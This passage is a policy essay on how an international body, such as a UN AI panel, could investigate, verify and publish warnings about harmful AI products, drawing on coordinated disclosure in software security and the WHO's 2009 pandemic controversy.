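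Gomez and colleagues draw on an older argument from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an action with uncertain, irreversible consequences has an easily overlooked drawback, because it removes the option of choosing differently after learning more. Gomez and colleagues conclude that investigators should treat an incident as severe until they can rule out irreversible harm. The argument is less one-sided for a public warning, because both waiting and warning can do irreversible harm. A patient may die before a delayed warning is published, and a small company may not recover from a false one, even if the body withdraws it.

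### What the calculation leaves out

If a body warns whenever it is 30% sure, about seven in ten of its warnings will be false alarms. Readers will notice and may ignore the next warning, which could be real. The body could include this warning fatigue in *C*. If that raises *C* from 10 to 20, warning now is worth 12 − 14 = −2, and the body should hold back.

A body that stays silent can also lose people's trust. If patients learn that it had known about the danger for a month, they may not rely on it again. The formula also omits the evidence that a warning can produce. After the first alert, doctors in other countries may check their own overdose cases and find more patients who had asked the assistant.

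The formula also gives odd results for enormous harms. A 1% chance of preventing harm equal to 10,000 bleeds counts as preventing 100 bleeds, which far outweighs a false alarm as harmful as 10. A body that published every such suspicion would be warning people constantly, often about dangers they could do nothing about. If someone may have stolen a model's weights, the body should usually tell governments and security teams before the public.

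All these numbers are guesses, and staff who already want to publish could choose ones that justify it. Staff should write down their estimates before calculating, and check whether the result changes when they halve or double each one. They must also decide how much weight to give a company's lost sales relative to people's injuries. I would give lost sales little weight in an urgent health case, though a false accusation also harms employees and users who rely on the product.

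### Asking the developer first

Once the body has a credible case, it should normally send the developer a verification request with enough detail for an engineer to find the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI incidents and flaws, and consulted 49 experts. To fix a fault, developers need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's app, for example) and the user's location. Most of the systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

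The request should also include a few questions that the developer can answer quickly: whether the assistant gave this advice, whether the company has changed it since, and how many users received a similar answer. In the same request, the body should set a deadline, explain what it intends to publish if no answer arrives, and ask the developer to preserve its logs.

The developer may first learn of the problem from the letter reporting it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So the first letter should ask for facts without accusing the developer of hiding them.

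Other developers may need a letter too. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many companies' models, but the organisations that receive reports don't by default share them with everyone affected. In the dosing case, the body should ask other popular assistants the same questions before it names one. Otherwise, frightened patients might switch to another assistant with the same fault.

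Before publication, the developer should see every factual claim about itself and have a chance to answer. OpenAI complained that it had not seen the report on the German wiki, and the body can easily avoid that objection. The body should correct any errors the developer points out and publish a short version of the reply with a link to the full text. However, the warning should not need the developer's approval, and the developer shouldn't be able to remove a claim just because it is embarrassing.

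How long to wait depends on the danger. Governments have 24 hours to respond to the WHO, while UNEP publishes its methane data after 30 days. An AI body could use several deadlines:

| Situation | Time to reply | What the public learns in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| People are being hurt and could protect themselves | 24 to 48 hours | A general alert, if the evidence supports one |
| The harm appears to have stopped | 10 to 15 days | Usually nothing |
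| Details would help attackers | Up to 90 days, to allow for a fix | That a problem exists, and any safe precautions |

The first two deadlines are similar to those EU and Californian law already set for developers' own incident reports, so a company could hardly claim that they are impossible to meet.

The body needs an exception for urgent danger. If people are likely to suffer serious harm before the deadline, and a warning would help them avoid it, the body should publish immediately and contact the developer at the same time. It should state that the developer has not yet had time to reply, and add the reply when it arrives. It should also limit the warning to what the emergency requires. For example, it should tell patients at once that a dose may be wrong, but it can report later on whether managers ignored an earlier complaint.

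### What software security does differently

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it later, usually after a deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, the report "will become public at the deadline", according to the notice that Google Project Zero (2019) sends to makers. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

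Google reported that makers fixed 97.7% of the flaws within the 90-day deadline, according to Security Magazine's account of the policy that took effect in January 2020. This shows that a fixed date is workable, though it doesn't prove that the deadline caused the fixes.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of telling the public about a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the product's maker. The team publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the date when the deadline expires (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). It withholds the technical details, and SecurityWeek reported that the change was not expected to affect attacks on new flaws. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that the maker of a component may fix a flaw long before the companies that use the component pass the fix on.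 Similarly, many companies build apps on another developer's AI model, and an early notice would prompt them to ask that developer whether their apps are affected.

A notice that a body has questioned a developer could do more damage in AI than in software security. Security specialists know that all software has flaws, so a new report about a well-known product doesn't shock them. But if a health body announces only that it has asked an AI company about dangerous doses, many readers will treat the question as a finding. The body should therefore explain in the notice what it doesn't yet know and what users should do in the meantime.

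A long period of secrecy makes sense for software flaws because criminals could exploit them before a fix is ready. In the dosing case there is no attacker, and patients can protect themselves as soon as they hear about the problem.

A developer that runs its assistant on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, without waiting 30 days for users to install a fix. But if people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer may never be able to correct every copy, and the warning may have to stay up much longer.

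### The risks of giving notice

A developer that knows about a warning in advance could ask for repeated extensions, go to court to stop publication, or change the assistant before anyone else can test it. Some of its logs may also be routinely deleted. The body can reduce most of these risks by finishing its tests and storing copies of the evidence in more than one country before it sends the letter.

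The body issuing the warning should grant the developer an extension only in return for something useful, such as a partial count of affected users and a date by which the developer will provide the rest. If the danger continues, the body can issue a general alert while it waits.

Lawsuits threaten the hospitals and researchers who supply the evidence more than they threaten the body, whose immunity may not cover them. So the body should agree with them beforehand who will hold the documents and who will speak in public. Asking the developer for comment can help in court. English judges, for example, have considered whether a publisher sought the other side's version when deciding whether the publisher acted responsibly.

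If the assistant starts giving correct doses the day after the letter arrives, patients benefit. The body should record the answers from before and after the change and publish the dates. It shouldn't present the change as an admission of fault, since developers update their products often and the timing might be a coincidence.

Once the evidence is safe, I think giving the developer short notice before publishing the warning is nearly always worth the remaining risk. The developer may be able to show in an hour that the screenshots are fake or that another company's app gave the advice. It could also fix a real fault by then.

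### Protecting sources and leaving out dangerous details

The verification request can expose a source before the warning is published. If an employee describes an internal log from 3 March, the body should not ask the company about that log. It could instead ask when the company first learned of wrong doses, since any patient's complaint might have prompted that question. In the warning, the body should use the employee's information only if others could also have supplied it, or if the employee understands the risk and agrees.

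Few existing channels offer much protection to people who report incidents. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports. Patients also need protection, because an age, a rare illness and a small hospital may together be enough to identify someone.

Some evidence, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on such images. A body investigating a case like Grok's should tell people not to send it these images and refer them to the authorities or hotlines that may lawfully handle the material.

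The body should also leave out anything that would help someone repeat the harm. If a certain phrase makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the body can name the model and the type of danger in the warning, and share the phrase only with the developer and a few trusted laboratories. Even in the dosing case, "ten times the correct dose" is safer to publish than the number of tablets, which a hurried reader might mistake for advice.

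When the body withholds evidence, readers have to take more on trust. To reduce this problem, the body can have an independent laboratory confirm the result publicly. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full evidence file that doesn't reveal its contents. If the body later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check that nobody has altered the evidence since the warning.

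### Updating and withdrawing a warning

A warning about an AI assistant can become outdated overnight, so it should include the date of issue, the version tested if known, and the date of the next review. The WHO's temporary recommendations in an emergency expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A month would suit most AI warnings better. If a warning expires without a new test, the body that issued it should state that it no longer knows whether the danger exists, so that readers don't take the expiry as proof of safety.

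An *update* reports that the situation has changed. If the developer announces a fix, the body should repeat its tests, with enough questions to catch a rare error, before telling people that the assistant is safer. The update should also make clear that the original warning was right when it came out.

A *correction* is for a claim that was wrong from the start, such as an incorrect number of patients. If the main claim was wrong, for example because the screenshots came from another company's product, the body should *withdraw* the warning. It should explain the mistake, name the developer it wrongly accused, and send the withdrawal to everyone who received the original. The old text should stay online with a clear label so that people can check the copies that will continue to circulate.

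### A model warning

In the following hypothetical example, the body has tested the assistant and given its developer 48 hours to reply. The advice comes first because some readers will read nothing else.

> **Check any blood-thinner dose from Assistant X (14 May)**
>
> Ask a doctor or pharmacist today to check any blood-thinner dose that Assistant X gave you. Do not stop the medicine on your own. If you are bleeding, get emergency help. Hospitals in Chile, Kenya and Portugal have treated thirty patients for internal bleeding, all of whom said they had asked Assistant X about their dose. In tests on 11 May, 9 of its 300 answers gave ten times the correct dose. We infer that its advice probably caused some of the bleeding. The developer received questions on 12 May and has not replied. Without its records, we do not know what caused the error or how many people it affected. We will publish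 the next update on 21 May.

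## Who gave the body the right to warn, and who can hold it to account

The developer of Assistant X could attack that warning without disputing its facts. It could object that its home government never agreed to let the body judge products, that the body takes money from people with their own interests, or that its staff don't understand large AI models. It could also complain that no court will hear its side and that a more secretive competitor has escaped attention. Some of these objections are partly right, even though the company has obvious reasons to make them.

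Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. By ruling they mean making rules and attaching penalties to breaking them. A warning doesn't order the developer to do anything, so it needs less justification than a binding trade ruling, but a company can still lose many of its customers because of it. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, count the WHO's warnings as global administration, their term for decisions like those of a national agency, made by bodies that often escape direct control by any one government or its courts.

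### What states agreed to

Even if lawyers can read a power to warn into a body's mandate, the states that created the body may never have meant to grant one. Buchanan and Keohane don't think state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments don't represent their own people and small countries often have little choice but to join institutions they dislike. They also don't think every state should have to consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. They do presume that a legitimate institution has the continuing support of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, but it can remain legitimate if a few of them refuse. For example, an institution meant to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected.

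The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and most European countries. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, and has proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

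This is broad support, but about 70 states didn't vote, and those in favour were appointing experts to summarise research, not approving a service that issues warnings naming companies. But the American objection carries less moral weight than it would if the leading developers were based elsewhere, since a government may want to protect its own companies. The objection still matters in practice because the United States could order those companies to hand over evidence, which the UN can't do.

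States also disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its experts. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write their own rules of procedure.

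Buchanan and Keohane add three tests that don't depend on votes:

- *Minimal moral acceptability*: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights.
- *Comparative benefit*: no feasible alternative would do the job significantly better.
- *Institutional integrity*: its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals.

The more of these tests an institution passes, the stronger its claim to support. A body that warned patients about wrong doses would easily pass the first. It would also have a good case on the second, because no single country's regulator sees patients in Chile, Kenya and Portugal. The alternative may also be a government acting alone. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) recount in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide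 for 18 days. They object that the department imposed and reversed the suspension at its own discretion, without a process laid down in law. A warning would have interfered with the company far less.

Integrity is the test a body is most likely to fail in a crisis, when it may claim powers that nobody has discussed. The WHO did this during SARS, and Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) trace part of today's International Health Regulations to that claim. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes similar behaviour by the UN Security Council and the EU.

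In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an "emergency trap". An organisation that has gained emergency powers finds it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency, and has more reason to. They think the WHO fell into this trap in 2009.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. On 25 April the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first international emergency under the new Regulations. On 11 June she declared a pandemic.

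According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, and the declaration directly triggered 11 of these agreements. The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. In early May 2009, the WHO deleted the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, Cohen and Carter (2010) presented the deletion as a change to the definition of a pandemic. They also quoted Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on risk communication, who said the WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of 2 billion likely cases. He complained that it kept the estimate even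 after a southern winter in which only one or two people in a thousand caught the virus in Australia and New Zealand.

The second charge was that experts had undisclosed interests. In 2004 the WHO published guidance advising countries that were considering antiviral drugs for a pandemic to stockpile them. Fred Hayden wrote the guidance while Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Hayden told Cohen and Carter that experts had filled out declarations of interest for the meeting that led to the guidance. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported that the WHO had not published the declarations and that Chan turned down the journalists' request to see them.

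The WHO also kept secret the names of the members of the Emergency Committee that advised Chan, except for its chair, John Mackenzie. It wanted to shield them from outside pressure, but the secrecy meant outsiders couldn't check whom they worked for. The WHO released the names in August 2010, after Chan had declared the pandemic over. Five of the 16 experts and advisers had current or past ties to the pharmaceutical industry, according to *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010). This doesn't show that the ties changed anyone's advice, but if the WHO had disclosed them in 2009, governments could have considered them before buying the vaccines.

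Researchers later estimated that the 2009 swine flu killed roughly 280,000 people worldwide in its first year, many of them under 65. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reported that Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who investigated the WHO's response for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, had wrongly called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was". The WHO was right that a new virus was spreading around the world, but it didn't explain clearly enough how dangerous the virus was to an ordinary patient.

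### What the reviewers found and what changed

Chan proposed an official review in January 2010. The review committee, led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, heard witnesses in public and had full access to the WHO's internal documents. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence of malfeasance. It concluded that the official definition of a pandemic had always depended only on how far a disease had spread, so the deletion had brought the website into line with that definition.

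Still, the committee blamed the WHO for making the change without notice or explanation, and for its reluctance to admit its part in the confusion. It found that the WHO had lacked a consistent, understandable measure of severity. It also found that hiding the experts' names had "paradoxically fed suspicions", and that the procedures for disclosing and managing their conflicts of interest were not robust or open enough.

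Under the Regulations, the Director-General appoints both the Emergency Committee and the committee that reviews its work, from the same list of experts. Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee, also sat on the review committee but resigned before it finished. Critics had complained of an "incestuous approach" to choosing the reviewers, according to IP-Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010). The public hearings and blunt criticism make the report fairly credible, but its finding of no malfeasance would have been more persuasive from reviewers Chan had not appointed.

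In May 2011 the World Health Assembly urged member states to support the committee's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. Starting with the committee on the respiratory disease MERS in 2013, the WHO has named the members of its emergency committees while they are still at work. That year it also simplified its pandemic phases and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments. But the Director-General still decides alone whether an emergency exists. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one group should decide whether there is an emergency and another should choose the measures. In an AI body, a committee that took no part in the investigation could decide whether the evidence justifies a warning.

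Kreuder-Sonnen has also tried to explain why the WHO kept its new powers after SARS but faced new limits after 2009. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article summarizing his book on the subject, he argues that the outcome depends on which side persuades others about whether the powers were proportionate. Defenders tend to win if people believe the crisis was severe and the measures worked, while critics tend to win if the measures seem unnecessary or their downsides excessive.

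If he is right, people will judge a warning partly by luck, because even a justified warning can turn out to be a false alarm and then look like exaggeration. A body can defend itself better if it said how likely it thought the danger was when it issued the warning. It should also find out what actions its warnings will trigger. If hospitals' contracts required them to drop any AI product named in an international warning, even a cautious notice could shut a company out of the market. The company would then lobby hard against every notice, as drug makers might lobby for a declaration that sells vaccines.

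### Who pays the UN panel and who sits on it

The UN's scientific panel on AI has repeated some of the WHO's mistakes. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues examined its preliminary report, which names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It doesn't disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. But without the information, readers can't rule it out. (One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory group that had recommended creating such a panel.)

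Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel could easily exclude all four from any decision about a named developer, since 36 members would remain. Research grants, shares and consultancy work are harder to deal with, because the panel cannot exclude a member over an interest it does not know about.

The panel also depends on developers for evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that its preliminary report warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet drew many of its claims about AI's abilities from tests and forecasts by developers or people close to them. The September brief on OpenAI's agents had a similar weakness, since OpenAI had supplied much of the evidence. Its findings could still be right, because a company has little reason to invent misconduct by its own agents, which makes its admissions more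 credible than its reassurances. The panel could state whether each important claim came from the developer, the victim or an independent test.

Thematic briefs like the one in September receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, according to Oweke. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over a cycle of reports, which allows several rounds of review, and governments approve its summaries line by line. That process wouldn't suit a warning, because the patients can't wait years and the developer's home government shouldn't edit the text. But a brief that names a company needs more checking than one on general trends, even if it is shorter. Two outside experts could check the central claims within a day or two, and the panel could publish their comments with the brief.

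Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over disagreement among its members. The panel's preliminary report says only that no member endorses every point. A minority opinion would help readers of a warning. For example, if five of 40 experts doubted that an AI assistant had caused the bleeding, a pharmacist would want to know why.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's work can be purely scientific, because choosing which risks and benefits to examine is political. He argues that the UN's plans to spread AI to poorer countries rely on investment, computing power and expertise from companies whose dominance the panel criticises. A UN body might therefore hesitate to offend a company that other parts of the UN want as a partner. Publishing the criteria for opening a case would make such hesitation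 easier to notice.

### Whether the body knows enough

A body may not need to know the cause of a fault to warn about it. A developer may say that only its own engineers understand the system, and this is often true of the cause. But to investigate Assistant X, a body would need pharmacologists who know the correct dose, statisticians, and people who can run repeatable tests. Few of them would have to know how to train a large model.

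The objection is stronger when a warning depends on how a model behaves inside a company. The UN panel has plenty of expertise, and one of its co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern machine learning. But its members live around the world and meet mostly online, so they could judge an investigation more easily than carry one out. A body in this position should pay independent laboratories to test the model.

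The best-informed people also tend to have the closest ties to the industry. Cohen and Carter found that drug companies, regulators and the WHO all drew on the same small pool of influenza experts. An AI body that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a developer or taken its money would lose much of the available knowledge. It could instead let them explain the technology and answer questions, and have people without those ties write the conclusions.

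### How a company could contest an error

If the body confuses Assistant X with another company's app and the developer loses a contract before anyone notices, a national court may refuse to hear the case because the body has immunity. The UN is formally required to offer another way to settle such claims, but it hasn't always done so. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims asked for compensation. The UN declined to consider their claims in 2013, and American courts upheld its immunity, so a company that lost sales is unlikely to be treated better.

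This is probably the most serious objection, because a right of reply doesn't help much if the body misjudges the reply. Kingsbury and colleagues list what a fair administrative decision usually includes: a hearing for those affected, stated reasons, independent review, and measures no harsher than necessary. Some international bodies already provide parts of this. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money laundering, lets even non-member states comment before it lists them as uncooperative. An athlete accused of doping gets a written decision with reasons and can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

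Courts can push international bodies to set up complaints procedures. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), German courts had refused to hear two men's employment claims against the European Space Agency because the agency had immunity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, but only after considering whether the men had other remedies, including some within the agency. A body with no complaints procedure would therefore have a weaker argument for immunity.

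The UN Security Council froze the assets of people on its blacklist of suspected terrorists without giving them a way to challenge the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures that applied the blacklist to one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. The following year, the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. A company named in a warning suffers less than a person whose bank account is frozen, but it could reasonably ask for a similar review.

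The review should normally take place after publication, because if filing a complaint suspended a warning, every developer would file one. The reviewers could meet within a few days and order a correction while the full review continued.

### Why open developers may look worse

Suppose one company has 12 incidents in a year and publishes 10, while another has 40 and publishes 1. On a public list, the first company would look ten times as dangerous, although the second had more than three times as many incidents. The first company's lawyers would probably then advise it to publish fewer the following year.

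Some countries may also receive more scrutiny than others. The UN panel's first brief dealt with an American company, partly because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators had published so much about the case. Models with downloadable weights raise a similar problem. Outsiders can test them thoroughly and will find more faults in them than in models they can reach only through the developer's website.

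Buchanan and Keohane treat selective enforcement as a failure of integrity. They cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. An AI body that investigated American companies and left Chinese ones alone, or the reverse, would deserve the same criticism.

Patients taking a dangerous dose still need to know about it, even if another company has hidden a similar problem. The body can't make scrutiny of companies perfectly even, but it can avoid making it more uneven. It should report which companies refused to answer its questions, and credit a developer that found and disclosed its own fault. It should not rank companies by their number of known incidents.

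### What a warning can cost the body

In February 2020 Israel suspended relations with the UN human rights office over the office's list of firms linked to Israeli settlements, and it later stopped issuing visas to the office's international staff. An AI body could also lose access if a developer closed the body's test accounts or a government refused to let its investigators in.

States can also target individuals. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. It objected to her cooperation with the International Criminal Court and to her letters accusing large companies, including American technology firms. In 2002 member states dismissed José Bustani as head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, after he clashed with the United States over inspections. An international tribunal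 later upheld parts of his complaint, as Kingsbury and colleagues note, but he didn't get his job back.

Losing a member can be the most expensive penalty. The United States, long the WHO's largest donor, left on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. By then the WHO had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Trump's order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and other crises, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and dues that the order called unfairly high compared with China's. In 2020 Trump had accused the WHO of trusting China's assurances too readily. If these reasons are taken at face value, the WHO was penalized partly for deferring too much to a government that withheld information, rather than for issuing unwelcome warnings.

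Staying quiet therefore does not reliably keep members or money. A body can protect itself better by spreading the risk. Tucker and colleagues recommend paying for the UN panel from a common pool, so that no government's donation supports a particular report. Multi-year funding agreements would also prevent a donor from stopping payments the week after a warning. Neither measure would help much against a powerful state that wanted to damage the whole organisation.

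### When silence becomes a veto

A cautious body might publish only what the developer has confirmed. That would avoid many errors and most disputes, but the developer could then prevent any warning by saying nothing.

The WHO's response to Ebola in West Africa shows the harm that deference to governments can do. The WHO knew of the outbreak by March 2014 but declared an emergency only on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. The criticism over swine flu may also have made officials more cautious, though the documents don't prove it. No government had a formal veto, but officials' fear of offending governments had some of the same effect.

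If the body has only a few blurry screenshots and no test results, it should stay silent about the product, even if the developer refuses to talk. The developer has not vetoed a warning in that case, because the evidence is too weak to publish. The developer does have a veto when the body withholds evidence it would have published had it come from a company that did not object.

Outsiders can rarely apply this test because they don't learn about warnings that were never published. The body could record when each case met its criteria, when it published a warning, and the reason for any delay. It could release these records after a year, with the sources' names removed. A manager who wanted to spare a developer would then have to record a reason that journalists could later read.

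### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards would answer much of this criticism, though each has gaps.

| Safeguard | Objections it helps to answer | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for opening cases and issuing warnings | Unapproved powers; uneven scrutiny | Staff can still bend vague criteria |
| Declared interests, with rules on who must step aside | Dependence on companies or governments | Loyalties and friendships that no form records |
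| Outside review of past decisions | Lack of competence; exaggeration; excessive caution | It comes too late for the people already harmed |
| A separate complaints panel | No court for a named company | It may lack the power to award compensation |

Publishing criteria takes very little effort. The WHO's experience in 2009 suggests that the body should also announce any change to them before applying it, and keep the old version online.

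Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling declared interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing each member's interests. A confidential system may attract more candidates, but a body that names companies will face accusations of bias almost at once and needs evidence that outsiders can check. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it, which leads buyers to assume the worst, perhaps correctly.

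Outside reviewers could check whether the body's confidence was justified. If it had issued 20 warnings and rated each as 75% likely to be correct, about 15 should have turned out right. Chance could easily explain 13 or 17, but 8 would suggest the body had been badly overconfident. The reviewers should also examine a sample of cases in which the body decided not to warn. Otherwise it could get a perfect record by warning only when the danger was already obvious.

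A complaints panel could be modeled on the World Bank's Inspection Panel. Since 1993, people who believe that a project the bank financed has harmed them have been able to complain to the panel. It investigates whether the bank broke its own policies and reports to the bank's board, not to the managers who ran the project. It can't order compensation, but its findings have embarrassed the bank into changing or abandoning projects.

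An AI body's complaints panel should hear from patients and hospitals as well as developers, because a failure to warn can do as much damage as a false accusation. It should be able to order a correction, a withdrawal or a fresh decision on whether to warn. The director who signs the warnings should have no part in choosing the panel's members.
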